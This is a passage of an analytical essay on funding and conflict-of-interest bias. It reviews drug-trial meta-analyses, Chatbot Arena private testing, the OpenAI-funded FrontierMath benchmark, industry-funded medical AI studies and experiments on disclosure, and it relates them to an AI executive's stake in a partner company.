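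The main evidence against a large effect comes from comparisons within meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines trials that ask roughly the same question, so its company-funded trials can be compared with its other trials without many irrelevant differences. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials, in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. They measured the gap with a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that company-funded trials exaggerate a treatment's benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which includes 1 and is therefore consistent with no bias.

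The picture changed when they divided the studies by what those studies had measured. Where the question was simply who had paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Where it was whether the funder could have influenced the trial, the ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). As an illustration, suppose that independent trials find a drug cuts the odds of a heart attack by 20%, an odds ratio of 0.80. Trials with a risk of funder influence would then be expected to give

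0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70,

a cut of 30%. The researchers had planned this split in advance, which makes it more credible, but they call for other teams to confirm it.

*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the database, which is not the primary analysis, gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding. In addition, 35% of the trials did not report who funded them, and no statistical method can fully make up for the missing data.

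These estimates are smaller than Oostrom's partly because her 49% is a share of the usual gap between treatments, which is often small. The meta-analyses also cover many kinds of treatment besides psychiatric drugs. The studies make it likely that funding bias exists but leave its size uncertain. If the split Nejstgaard found is real, a funder's control over the trial matters more than the funding itself. It would then be more urgent for an AI lab to keep a conflicted executive away from the design, analysis and publication of an experiment than to exclude the executive's venture from it.

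### Weak competitors and awkward doses

A sponsor can often improve its drug's chances before a trial enrols its first patient. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. They removed the drug names and doses from 30 abstracts and asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, to judge which drug had performed better. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

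Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible reasons, and one of the main ones was the choice of doses. By the mid-1990s, several studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without helping patients more. Some later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. In other trials, researchers capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered most effective.

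Trial results can also depend on how quickly patients reach a useful dose. Doctors have to increase the dose of some antipsychotics gradually but can start others at full strength. In a short trial, patients on the slower drug may have had only a few weeks at a useful dose when the researchers take their final measurements. A check of randomisation or blinding would not detect any of this.

Heres and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Only repeating the trial with a fairer dose could prove it. They thought most of the problems were subtle and did not suspect sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. A company's scientists may know their own drug much better than their competitor's, and choose a poor dose of the competitor's drug in good faith. Heres and colleagues proposed letting the competitor suggest the dose for its own drug.

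The three claims in the paper's title, that olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine, cannot all be true if the comparisons measure the same thing. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine was more effective than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. This supports the first two claims and contradicts the third. Pooling helped because several companies with opposing interests had tested the same drugs, and it would help much less if one company had run nearly all the trials.

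Funders still seem to favour particular comparisons. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials of an epilepsy drug in children, found a strong association between who funded a trial and what the researchers compared the drug with (p = 0.006). Such an association can be innocent, since regulators may ask companies for a different type of trial from the one a hospital doctor would find most useful.

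### Missing trials

Selective publication is the best documented cause of funding bias because, for drugs, there is a list of the trials that should have been published. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA. Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to find 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then looked for each one in the medical journals (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2008).

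| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

Published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the journals than in the FDA's data, with individual drugs looking 11% to 69% more effective. These differences could arise without anyone inventing a result. Turner and colleagues could not tell to what extent companies had withheld trials or journal editors had rejected them.

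Oostrom's data suggest that sponsors played a large part in which results were published. A good result made publication more likely for all drugs, but much more so when the drug's maker had sponsored the trial. She estimated that missing trials could explain between about half and 90% of the sponsorship effect she found, depending on how many were missing. The design features she could measure, such as dose, trial length and patients' age, explained about 4%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true share could be as high as 45%.

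This is hard to reconcile with Heres's emphasis on doses, unless the design tricks differ between trials. A trial can make risperidone look worse with a high dose or clozapine look worse with a low one, so an average across trials could miss both effects. Oostrom also held the pair of drugs constant, so her estimate leaves out any advantage a sponsor gets from choosing a weak comparison drug.

Turner's group repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants. All 15 trials that the FDA considered positive were published. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results stated plainly, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and six were unpublished. The sponsor published the remaining two only as a single combined paper, which handled patient dropouts differently and reported a statistically significant benefit. The two trials' individual, non-significant results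 appeared several pages into the results section.

Publication had inflated the apparent effect of the older drugs from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations. For the newer drugs, it rose from 0.24 to 0.29, and the inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. The improvement came after journals and the US government began requiring companies to register their trials, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed. With only four drugs, a single company's habits could have strongly influenced the result.

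### Conclusions that go further than the data

Authors also choose how to describe a result. The Cochrane risk ratio of 0.83 means that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. If, for illustration, 90% of independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of sponsored studies would. Only six papers had examined whether conclusions matched results.

Systematic reviews summarise trials that other people have run, which makes it easier to separate the wording of the conclusions from the data. Two reviews of the same drug draw on much the same trials, so their numbers should be similar. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, compared 983 systematic reviews of drugs and 15 of devices. Reviews by authors with financial conflicts had similar numerical results to the rest, but reached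 favourable conclusions almost twice as often, with a risk ratio of 1.96 (1.23 to 3.13).

A favourable reviewer might, for instance, call a small benefit "clinically important" where someone else would call it "modest", and neither description would be false. A careful reader can correct for this by checking the numbers, if they are published. OpenAI published the numbers behind its claim about DNA damage, but not those behind its comparison with contract laboratories' stem-cell lines.

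### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

The practices that bias drug research could easily arise at an AI lab. Researchers can compare a new model with a poorly configured competing model, leave out failed experiments, or write a summary that overstates the results. They can do all of this while running each test correctly and believing what they report. Sponsored drug trials were at least as rigorous as others by the usual measures, so a lab's technical skill is little reassurance about what it chooses to test and publish.

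The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI labs. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the FDA receives a plan for each trial before it starts and the results afterwards. Nobody holds a similar list of the experiments that OpenAI ran with Retro, so outsiders can't calculate figures equivalent to Turner and colleagues' 94% and 51%. Psychiatrists also agree that a patient has responded to an antidepressant if their score on a depression scale falls by at least half, normally after about eight weeks. OpenAI and Retro could choose their own markers, when to measure them and what counted as a hit.

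This extra freedom could make funding bias worse in AI than in medicine. Nutrition research offers some evidence, since a company can sell fruit juice without first proving to a regulator that it is good for people. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had funded the study. Of the 35 intervention studies, 16 were funded by industry alone, and none of those had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven being among those 19 would be less than 1%. But the companies may also have asked different questions from the other researchers, and nobody has repeated Oostrom's antidepressant analysis for drinks.

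Released AI models are easier to test than medical treatments. Outsiders can test one in a few days, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a clinical trial, and may soon catch a lab that exaggerates. This protects the public from some false claims about general models such as ChatGPT. It does little to protect against false claims about a custom model that only the lab and an executive's venture can use, where a personal stake is most likely to matter.

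The medical studies also concern a different kind of interest from Altman's. A drug company that funds a trial owns the product, and Ahn's investigators ran the trials themselves. Altman owned a stake in OpenAI's partner but, by OpenAI's account, was not directly involved in the project. His stake could therefore bias the result only by influencing people who did not share it, who perhaps wanted to please him. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

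OpenAI would have wanted its model to look good even if a stranger had owned Retro, so the question is how much an executive's private stake adds to the lab's existing bias. The best clue comes from Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, who found that shareholding went with favourable outcomes even after they adjusted for company funding, though their data could barely separate the two. There is also no formula for converting the size of a stake into an amount of bias. Ahn and colleagues counted a paid trip in the same way as a large shareholding, so their odds ratio can't show whether a larger stake does more harm.

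Medicine has a clearer standard for what researchers should disclose. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial reports, recommends that they disclose every author's interests and any steps taken to keep those interests from affecting the trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting. OpenAI's note about Altman's investment in Retro barely covered such steps.

These comparisons all depend on published studies, so they are a better guide to AI labs' capability claims than to their safety judgments. If a lab skips a safety test because the delay would hurt an executive's venture, there may be no report to compare with an independent one.

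## Audits of AI benchmarks and studies of industry-funded AI research

Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of them. The closest equivalent in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Labs can enter unreleased models under code names, so an outsider who collects enough of these comparisons can count models that a lab tested there and never published.

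In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about 2 million contests between models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected further contests themselves between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A lab could see how each version performed and publish the score of only one.

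### How the best of several scores misleads

The site rates models on a scale where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Leaving ties aside,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. Suppose a lab enters five copies of the same model, whose true rating is 1,200, and they score 1,186, 1,194, 1,201, 1,206 and 1,213. The scores average 1,200, but if the lab publishes only the highest, it overstates the model's rating by 13 points, even though every vote was honest.

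If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

true rating + *c* × σ,

where *c* grows with the number of copies. The table uses a σ of 11 points, which is roughly what the margins of error in one of Singh's experiments imply.

| Copies tested | *c* | Expected overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
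| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

In that experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of a small model without telling the site's operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. This is true, since with a σ of 11, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that picks the higher score is taking advantage of that error.

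LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. In their summary, they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in the main text they reported about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how widely the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the noise in the experiment with identical copies. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

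They added that the bias fades as new people vote. Suppose a lab publishes a model that has 2,000 votes and a score that is 17 points too high by luck. If the site gives all votes equal weight, another 2,000 would halve the error, and another 18,000 would reduce it to less than two points. However, labs usually announce a model's ranking on the day they release it, when the error is largest.

Private testing can also find a version that really is better. The 38-point gap between the versions of the larger model is hard to explain by noise alone, and the operators argue that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. Their argument is reasonable if the lab then releases the version it tested. With Llama 4, Meta released a different model from the one that ranked so highly, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

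### Who could test privately

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. The operators reply that they published their rules in March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many versions as the site can handle. Both accounts could be largely true, because a university team that releases one model a year has few versions to compare and may not realise that it could enter several.

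Large developers also received more of the site's data. Singh estimates that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely available weights shared about 30%. To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators objected that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence of how human voters would judge the model. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the real leaderboard, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

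The researchers had an interest of their own, which they disclosed. Most of the team's leaders worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and the study began because they suspected the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. Their count of 27 Meta models is less open to interpretation than their simulation, and the leaderboard's operators did not dispute that labs test many versions.

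Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The operators instead promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. A lab that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, although according to the table its score could still be 17 points too high.

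### FrontierMath

Meta chose which of its Chatbot Arena scores to publish but did not pay for the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and owned the questions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to commission 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

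Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on the benchmark. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions until people complained.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Epoch's associate director as saying that the contract limited what Epoch could say and that Epoch should have insisted on openness with contributors. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could have mentioned a company without naming it. Even that might not have been enough for a mathematician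 who was willing to help one AI company but not another.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI has denied using them to guide the model's development. The associate director described the ban on training as "a verbal agreement", a weak safeguard for such a prominent test. A lab with the solutions could also gain an advantage without training on them, by trying several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the best score, much as a lab can on Chatbot Arena. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 reserved problems, according to The Decoder's *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

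Fifty problems are enough for only a rough check. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, the standard deviation of its score on 50 of them is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

A model that had memorised many of the other solutions would probably score noticeably lower on the reserved set, but if its unfair advantage were only five points, the difference could easily be mistaken for chance.

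Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. These changes would fix most of the secrecy, but OpenAI still owns the problems and has since commissioned a harder set.

### Medical AI

Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath show how a score can become biased, but not how often this happens. To find out how often, researchers need to compare many evaluations, as they have with drug trials. The closest equivalent in AI compares evaluations of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays.

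*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of products already on sale. Fifteen tested the software without a doctor's help, and four of those had industry funding.

| Funding | Studies | Share of fractures detected (95% interval) | Share of healthy cases cleared (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4 | 94% (89% to 97%) | 86% (83% to 90%) |
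| Other or none | 11 | 89% (82% to 94%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

On these figures, if 300 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, the software in the industry-funded studies would find 282 of the fractures and raise 98 false alarms, compared with 267 and 70 in the other studies. A product set to flag more doubtful cases would show the same pattern without being any more accurate. The intervals also overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

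Part of the gap may come from how researchers decided which patients had fractures. Two of the 11 other studies relied on CT scans, which can reveal breaks that an ordinary X-ray misses, and the software found only 42% and 72% of the fractures in those two studies. None of the industry-funded studies used CT. The companies may have had practical reasons, since many patients with a suspected fracture never have a CT scan. But an easier reference standard can make a product look better, as a weak comparison drug can in a drug trial, even if the researchers count every case correctly.

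Other reviews have counted how many studies of medical AI were independent of the product's maker. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) covered products for reading scans, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered products for eye images, and *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* covered software that analyses tissue samples.

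| Field | Products | Studies | Independent of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 173 | 421 added since a 2020 review | 45% |
| Eye images | 36 | 131 | 38% |
| Tissue samples | 26 | 23 | 17% |

In radiology, the share had been 49% in the 2020 review, a difference that chance could explain. The low shares mean that a hospital often has nothing to compare the maker's results with. In the review of eye products, only 8% of the studies tested two or more products against each other. The low shares do not show that the makers' results are wrong, and a company often has to run the first studies because nobody else has the product.

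### Labs' reports on their own models

A lab can also make its model look better by being careless about how it obtains competitors' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with freely available weights. In 22 of them, the developers copied at least some competitors' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. Only eight teams reran all the models under one set-up, and only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a lab may have no way to run a competitor's model. Copied scores could also make a new model look worse than it is, so these counts show that the comparisons could be biased, but not in which direction.

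In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They rated how thoroughly each evaluated possible harms in seven areas, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

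This large gap is partly a result of the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on these seven subjects, so the sample would rarely have included studies that covered none of them, whereas it included developers' reports regardless of what they covered. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its findings are accurate or favourable.

The researchers' ten interviews with people at AI developers give better evidence about motives. One interviewee said evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business figures or were legally required. Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Reporting on those costs was fairly common until it fell sharply after 2023, so the companies evidently knew how to do it.

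Profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In reports published at release, companies and non-profit developers both averaged 0.56, and universities did only slightly better at 0.77. Non-profits may have fewer staff for such work, as one interviewee suggested, but they also want people to admire their models. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with outside testers on subjects such as biological weapons, so their study can't show whether labs understate the most serious dangers.

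### AI papers with industry ties

About 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing published between 2000 and 2024 had an author from industry, and by 2024 the share was more than a third. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, calculated this from the affiliations printed on the papers. They did not compare the papers' results. They noted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to provide a conflict-of-interest statement.

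Authors would probably comply with such a rule. In late 2022, the same conferences began requiring each paper to include a section on its limitations. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, checked 15,944 papers accepted after that and found only 95 without a separate limitations section. However, an author can meet that requirement with a few harmless remarks, and could do the same with a statement of interests.

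Industry-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The industry-funded papers may be better, or may rely on computing power that other researchers lack. But if industry-funded work is biased, its higher citation rate will spread that bias to more readers.

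Funding may also affect which questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on bias came to depend on the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use the models, such as medical errors and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Because the universities neglected these problems too, commercial interests can explain only a little of the neglect. The study excluded system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with new models.

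A study of social media research gives a better idea of how many ties go unreported. The field is different, but Meta, Google and Microsoft are prominent in both. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for industry ties behind 295 papers in leading journals. They found that 49% of the papers had an author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from a social media company. Readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the papers. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The definition is broad and includes having written a paper with a company employee, which some authors may not have considered a competing interest.

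Industry ties were also more common than average in research on why users share false stories, and less common in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had steered researchers towards the first topic or supported people who already preferred it.

None of these studies is as strong as the drug-trial comparisons. Husarek and colleagues came closest, but they had only 15 studies and ran no statistical test, while Oostrom had 509 trials and could compare the same drug under different sponsors. A similar study of AI looks feasible. Researchers could compare the benchmark score a developer announced for each model with the score outsiders got using the same model, questions and settings. If the developers' scores were consistently higher, differences in model quality could not be the reason.

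### The missing evidence on executives' stakes

Even that study would be only indirect evidence about an executive's venture, because it would measure what happens when a lab grades its own model. FrontierMath and the industry-funded fracture studies concern companies that pay for a test, but the tests at Retro took place inside a company that the lab's chief executive partly owned.

The methods in these studies would mostly miss such a stake. A search of funding statements would find nothing if, as OpenAI says, no money changed hands. A search of affiliations would find the OpenAI researchers who worked on the protein model, but not Altman, who was not a listed contributor. Bak-Coleman's search covered jobs, grants and joint papers, so it would also have missed Altman's shares.

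Measuring how much an executive's stake adds to a lab's existing bias would take about 100 AI partnerships, 50 in which an executive held a stake and 50 in which none did. A sample of that size would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Ahn and colleagues found in drug trials (78% positive results against 52%). The court's list of Altman's investments has nine companies, and only about half of them use OpenAI's models.

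## Experiments on disclosure, and what a useful disclosure contains

Until researchers can measure how much an executive's stake biases a lab's claims, the usual precaution is to disclose the stake. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is easy and lets everyone carry on as before. In theory, people who know about a conflict will discount the advice by roughly the right amount. Researchers have tested this theory for about twenty years and found that disclosure can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on the circumstances.

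### The jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars, each of which held between $10 and $30. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew the range of values and wrote a suggestion for an estimator to read.

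Estimators always earned more for accurate answers, as did advisers in a "shared interest" group. In the other two groups, advisers earned more if the estimator's answer was too high, up to $5.50 for an answer more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in the "disclosed conflict" group read about this incentive in large type directly under the adviser's suggestion, while those in the "hidden conflict" group did not know about it. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title as the paper, gives the results for 147 students.

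| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, the advisers' suggestions were $4.00 higher. The estimators did become more sceptical, since the gap between the average suggestion and the average answer grew by $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02. But this was too little to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their answers rose by

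$4.00 − $2.67 = $1.33.

That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but the increase in the size of their errors probably is not (p < 0.01).

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a suggestion may exaggerate it more to compensate. An adviser may also feel it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

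To correct for a conflict, a listener must know how far it has moved the advice, and the note the estimators saw under the suggestion didn't include that. People also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain describes another experiment in which 112 students answered questions on subjects such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Similarly, someone who reads that a protein is 50 times better may still think it is enormously better after learning that the lab's chief executive owns shares in the company that tested it.

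A weakness of the coin experiment is that students tended to underestimate the coins' value, so an exaggerated suggestion sometimes brought them closer to the right amount. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the estimators who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right as a group, but they did worse individually because their guesses were more scattered.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and advisers who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice significantly more, and discounting tended to make their answers more accurate, but they had to correct for advice that was $19,000 higher.

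### Pressure to go along with the advice

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes experiments with pairs of strangers on the street or on a university campus. One person advised the other on which of two lotteries to choose. Both lotteries offered prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Nearly everyone in a pilot test had preferred the same lottery, but the adviser won something only if the chooser took the worse one. The choosers could see all the prizes, so they did not depend on the adviser for information.

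The table gives the share of choosers who took the worse lottery in the first five of the paper's six experiments. A dash means the researchers did not test that arrangement.

| Experiment | Conflict hidden | A third party disclosed it | The adviser disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prize of $20 | 42% | – | 76% |
| Top prize of $50 | 30% | – | 75% |
| Third party compared with adviser | – | 53% | 75% |
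| Adviser unaware, or aware, of the third party's disclosure | – | 43% unaware, 60% aware | 77% |
| Chooser decided in private | 12% | – | 42% |
| Chooser decided in front of the adviser, then could reconsider alone | 21%, then 21% | – | 71%, then 41% |

In the first two experiments, choosers who heard a disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it. A disclosure such as "I get a prize if you choose B" is partly a request, and a chooser facing the adviser has to refuse it openly. Choosers felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the conflict, and many changed their minds once the adviser had left.

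The first experiment also produced some evidence of moral licensing. If the chooser took the worse lottery, the adviser could enter either one. Of the advisers who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took the better lottery for themselves, compared with 33% of those whose conflict was hidden. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

The sums were small, and many people would give up a few dollars to avoid an awkward moment. But the effect was at least as large when the researchers raised the top prize from $20 to $50.

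A member of the public who reads an OpenAI announcement feels no such pressure, because Altman will never know what they thought of it. An OpenAI employee reviewing a deal is in a much more awkward position. If the chief executive mentions in a meeting that he owns a third of the company under discussion, the reviewer learns something important but may also take the remark as a request to approve the deal. None of these experiments involved employees, but an employee has more reason than a stranger to please the person who would benefit. A lab could reduce the pressure by having its lawyers tell reviewers about the stake and by letting reviewers record their opinions before the executive sees them.

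### When the adviser can give up the conflict

In the coin, house and lottery experiments, the adviser could not avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when the adviser has a choice. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900. Listeners saw only nine of the dots and won $5 if their guess was within ten of the correct number.

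The first experiment had 97 pairs, in which the adviser earned more if the listener guessed too high. Disclosure again did harm, as the average advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when it was disclosed.

In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose whether to be paid $5 if the listener's guess was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When the listener would not learn which they had chosen, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33% did. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

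A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. Listeners did better because mandatory disclosure cut the share of advisers who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%. Advisers who accepted it anyway gave advice that was 146 dots too high, almost the same as the 144 dots without disclosure.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure in this experiment, but the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen to reveal nothing. Readers of a lab's announcement get no such notice, so if it doesn't mention executives' investments, they can't tell whether there are none or the lab left them out.

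Real payments to doctors suggest that people find small interests easier to give up than large ones. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study of US states that made drug companies' payments public. Payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 but rose for those who had been accepting more. The article also cites research that found little change in average payments under the later federal law, with larger sums going to fewer doctors.

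If AI executives behave similarly, a disclosure rule might lead many of them to sell, or stop buying, small stakes in their lab's customers. It would be less likely to make Altman sell shares in Retro worth $258 million, which is the kind of stake that matters most.

### Doctors and peer reviewers

Unlike the estimators and choosers, people who read research can examine the methods, and they seldom meet the person with the conflict. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 internists abstracts describing trials of three made-up drugs, and randomly varied each trial's rigor and funding source. The doctors rightly had more confidence in the more rigorous trials. But if a drug company had funded a trial, they considered it less rigorous and were less willing to prescribe the drug, regardless of the trial's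 actual quality. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains. So some may have shown more suspicion than they would at work.

Two later experiments found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), general practitioners read abstracts from a representative sample of published trials, with or without details of funding and authors' conflicts. Their confidence in the conclusions did not differ significantly. They rated the treatment's benefit lower when the abstract included both details, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), so a modest effect remains possible. In *The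 effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists considered a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable with and without a note that a company had funded it. Those who met drug-company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. AI has a similar difficulty, because many of the people best able to assess a lab's claims work for labs or have worked with them.

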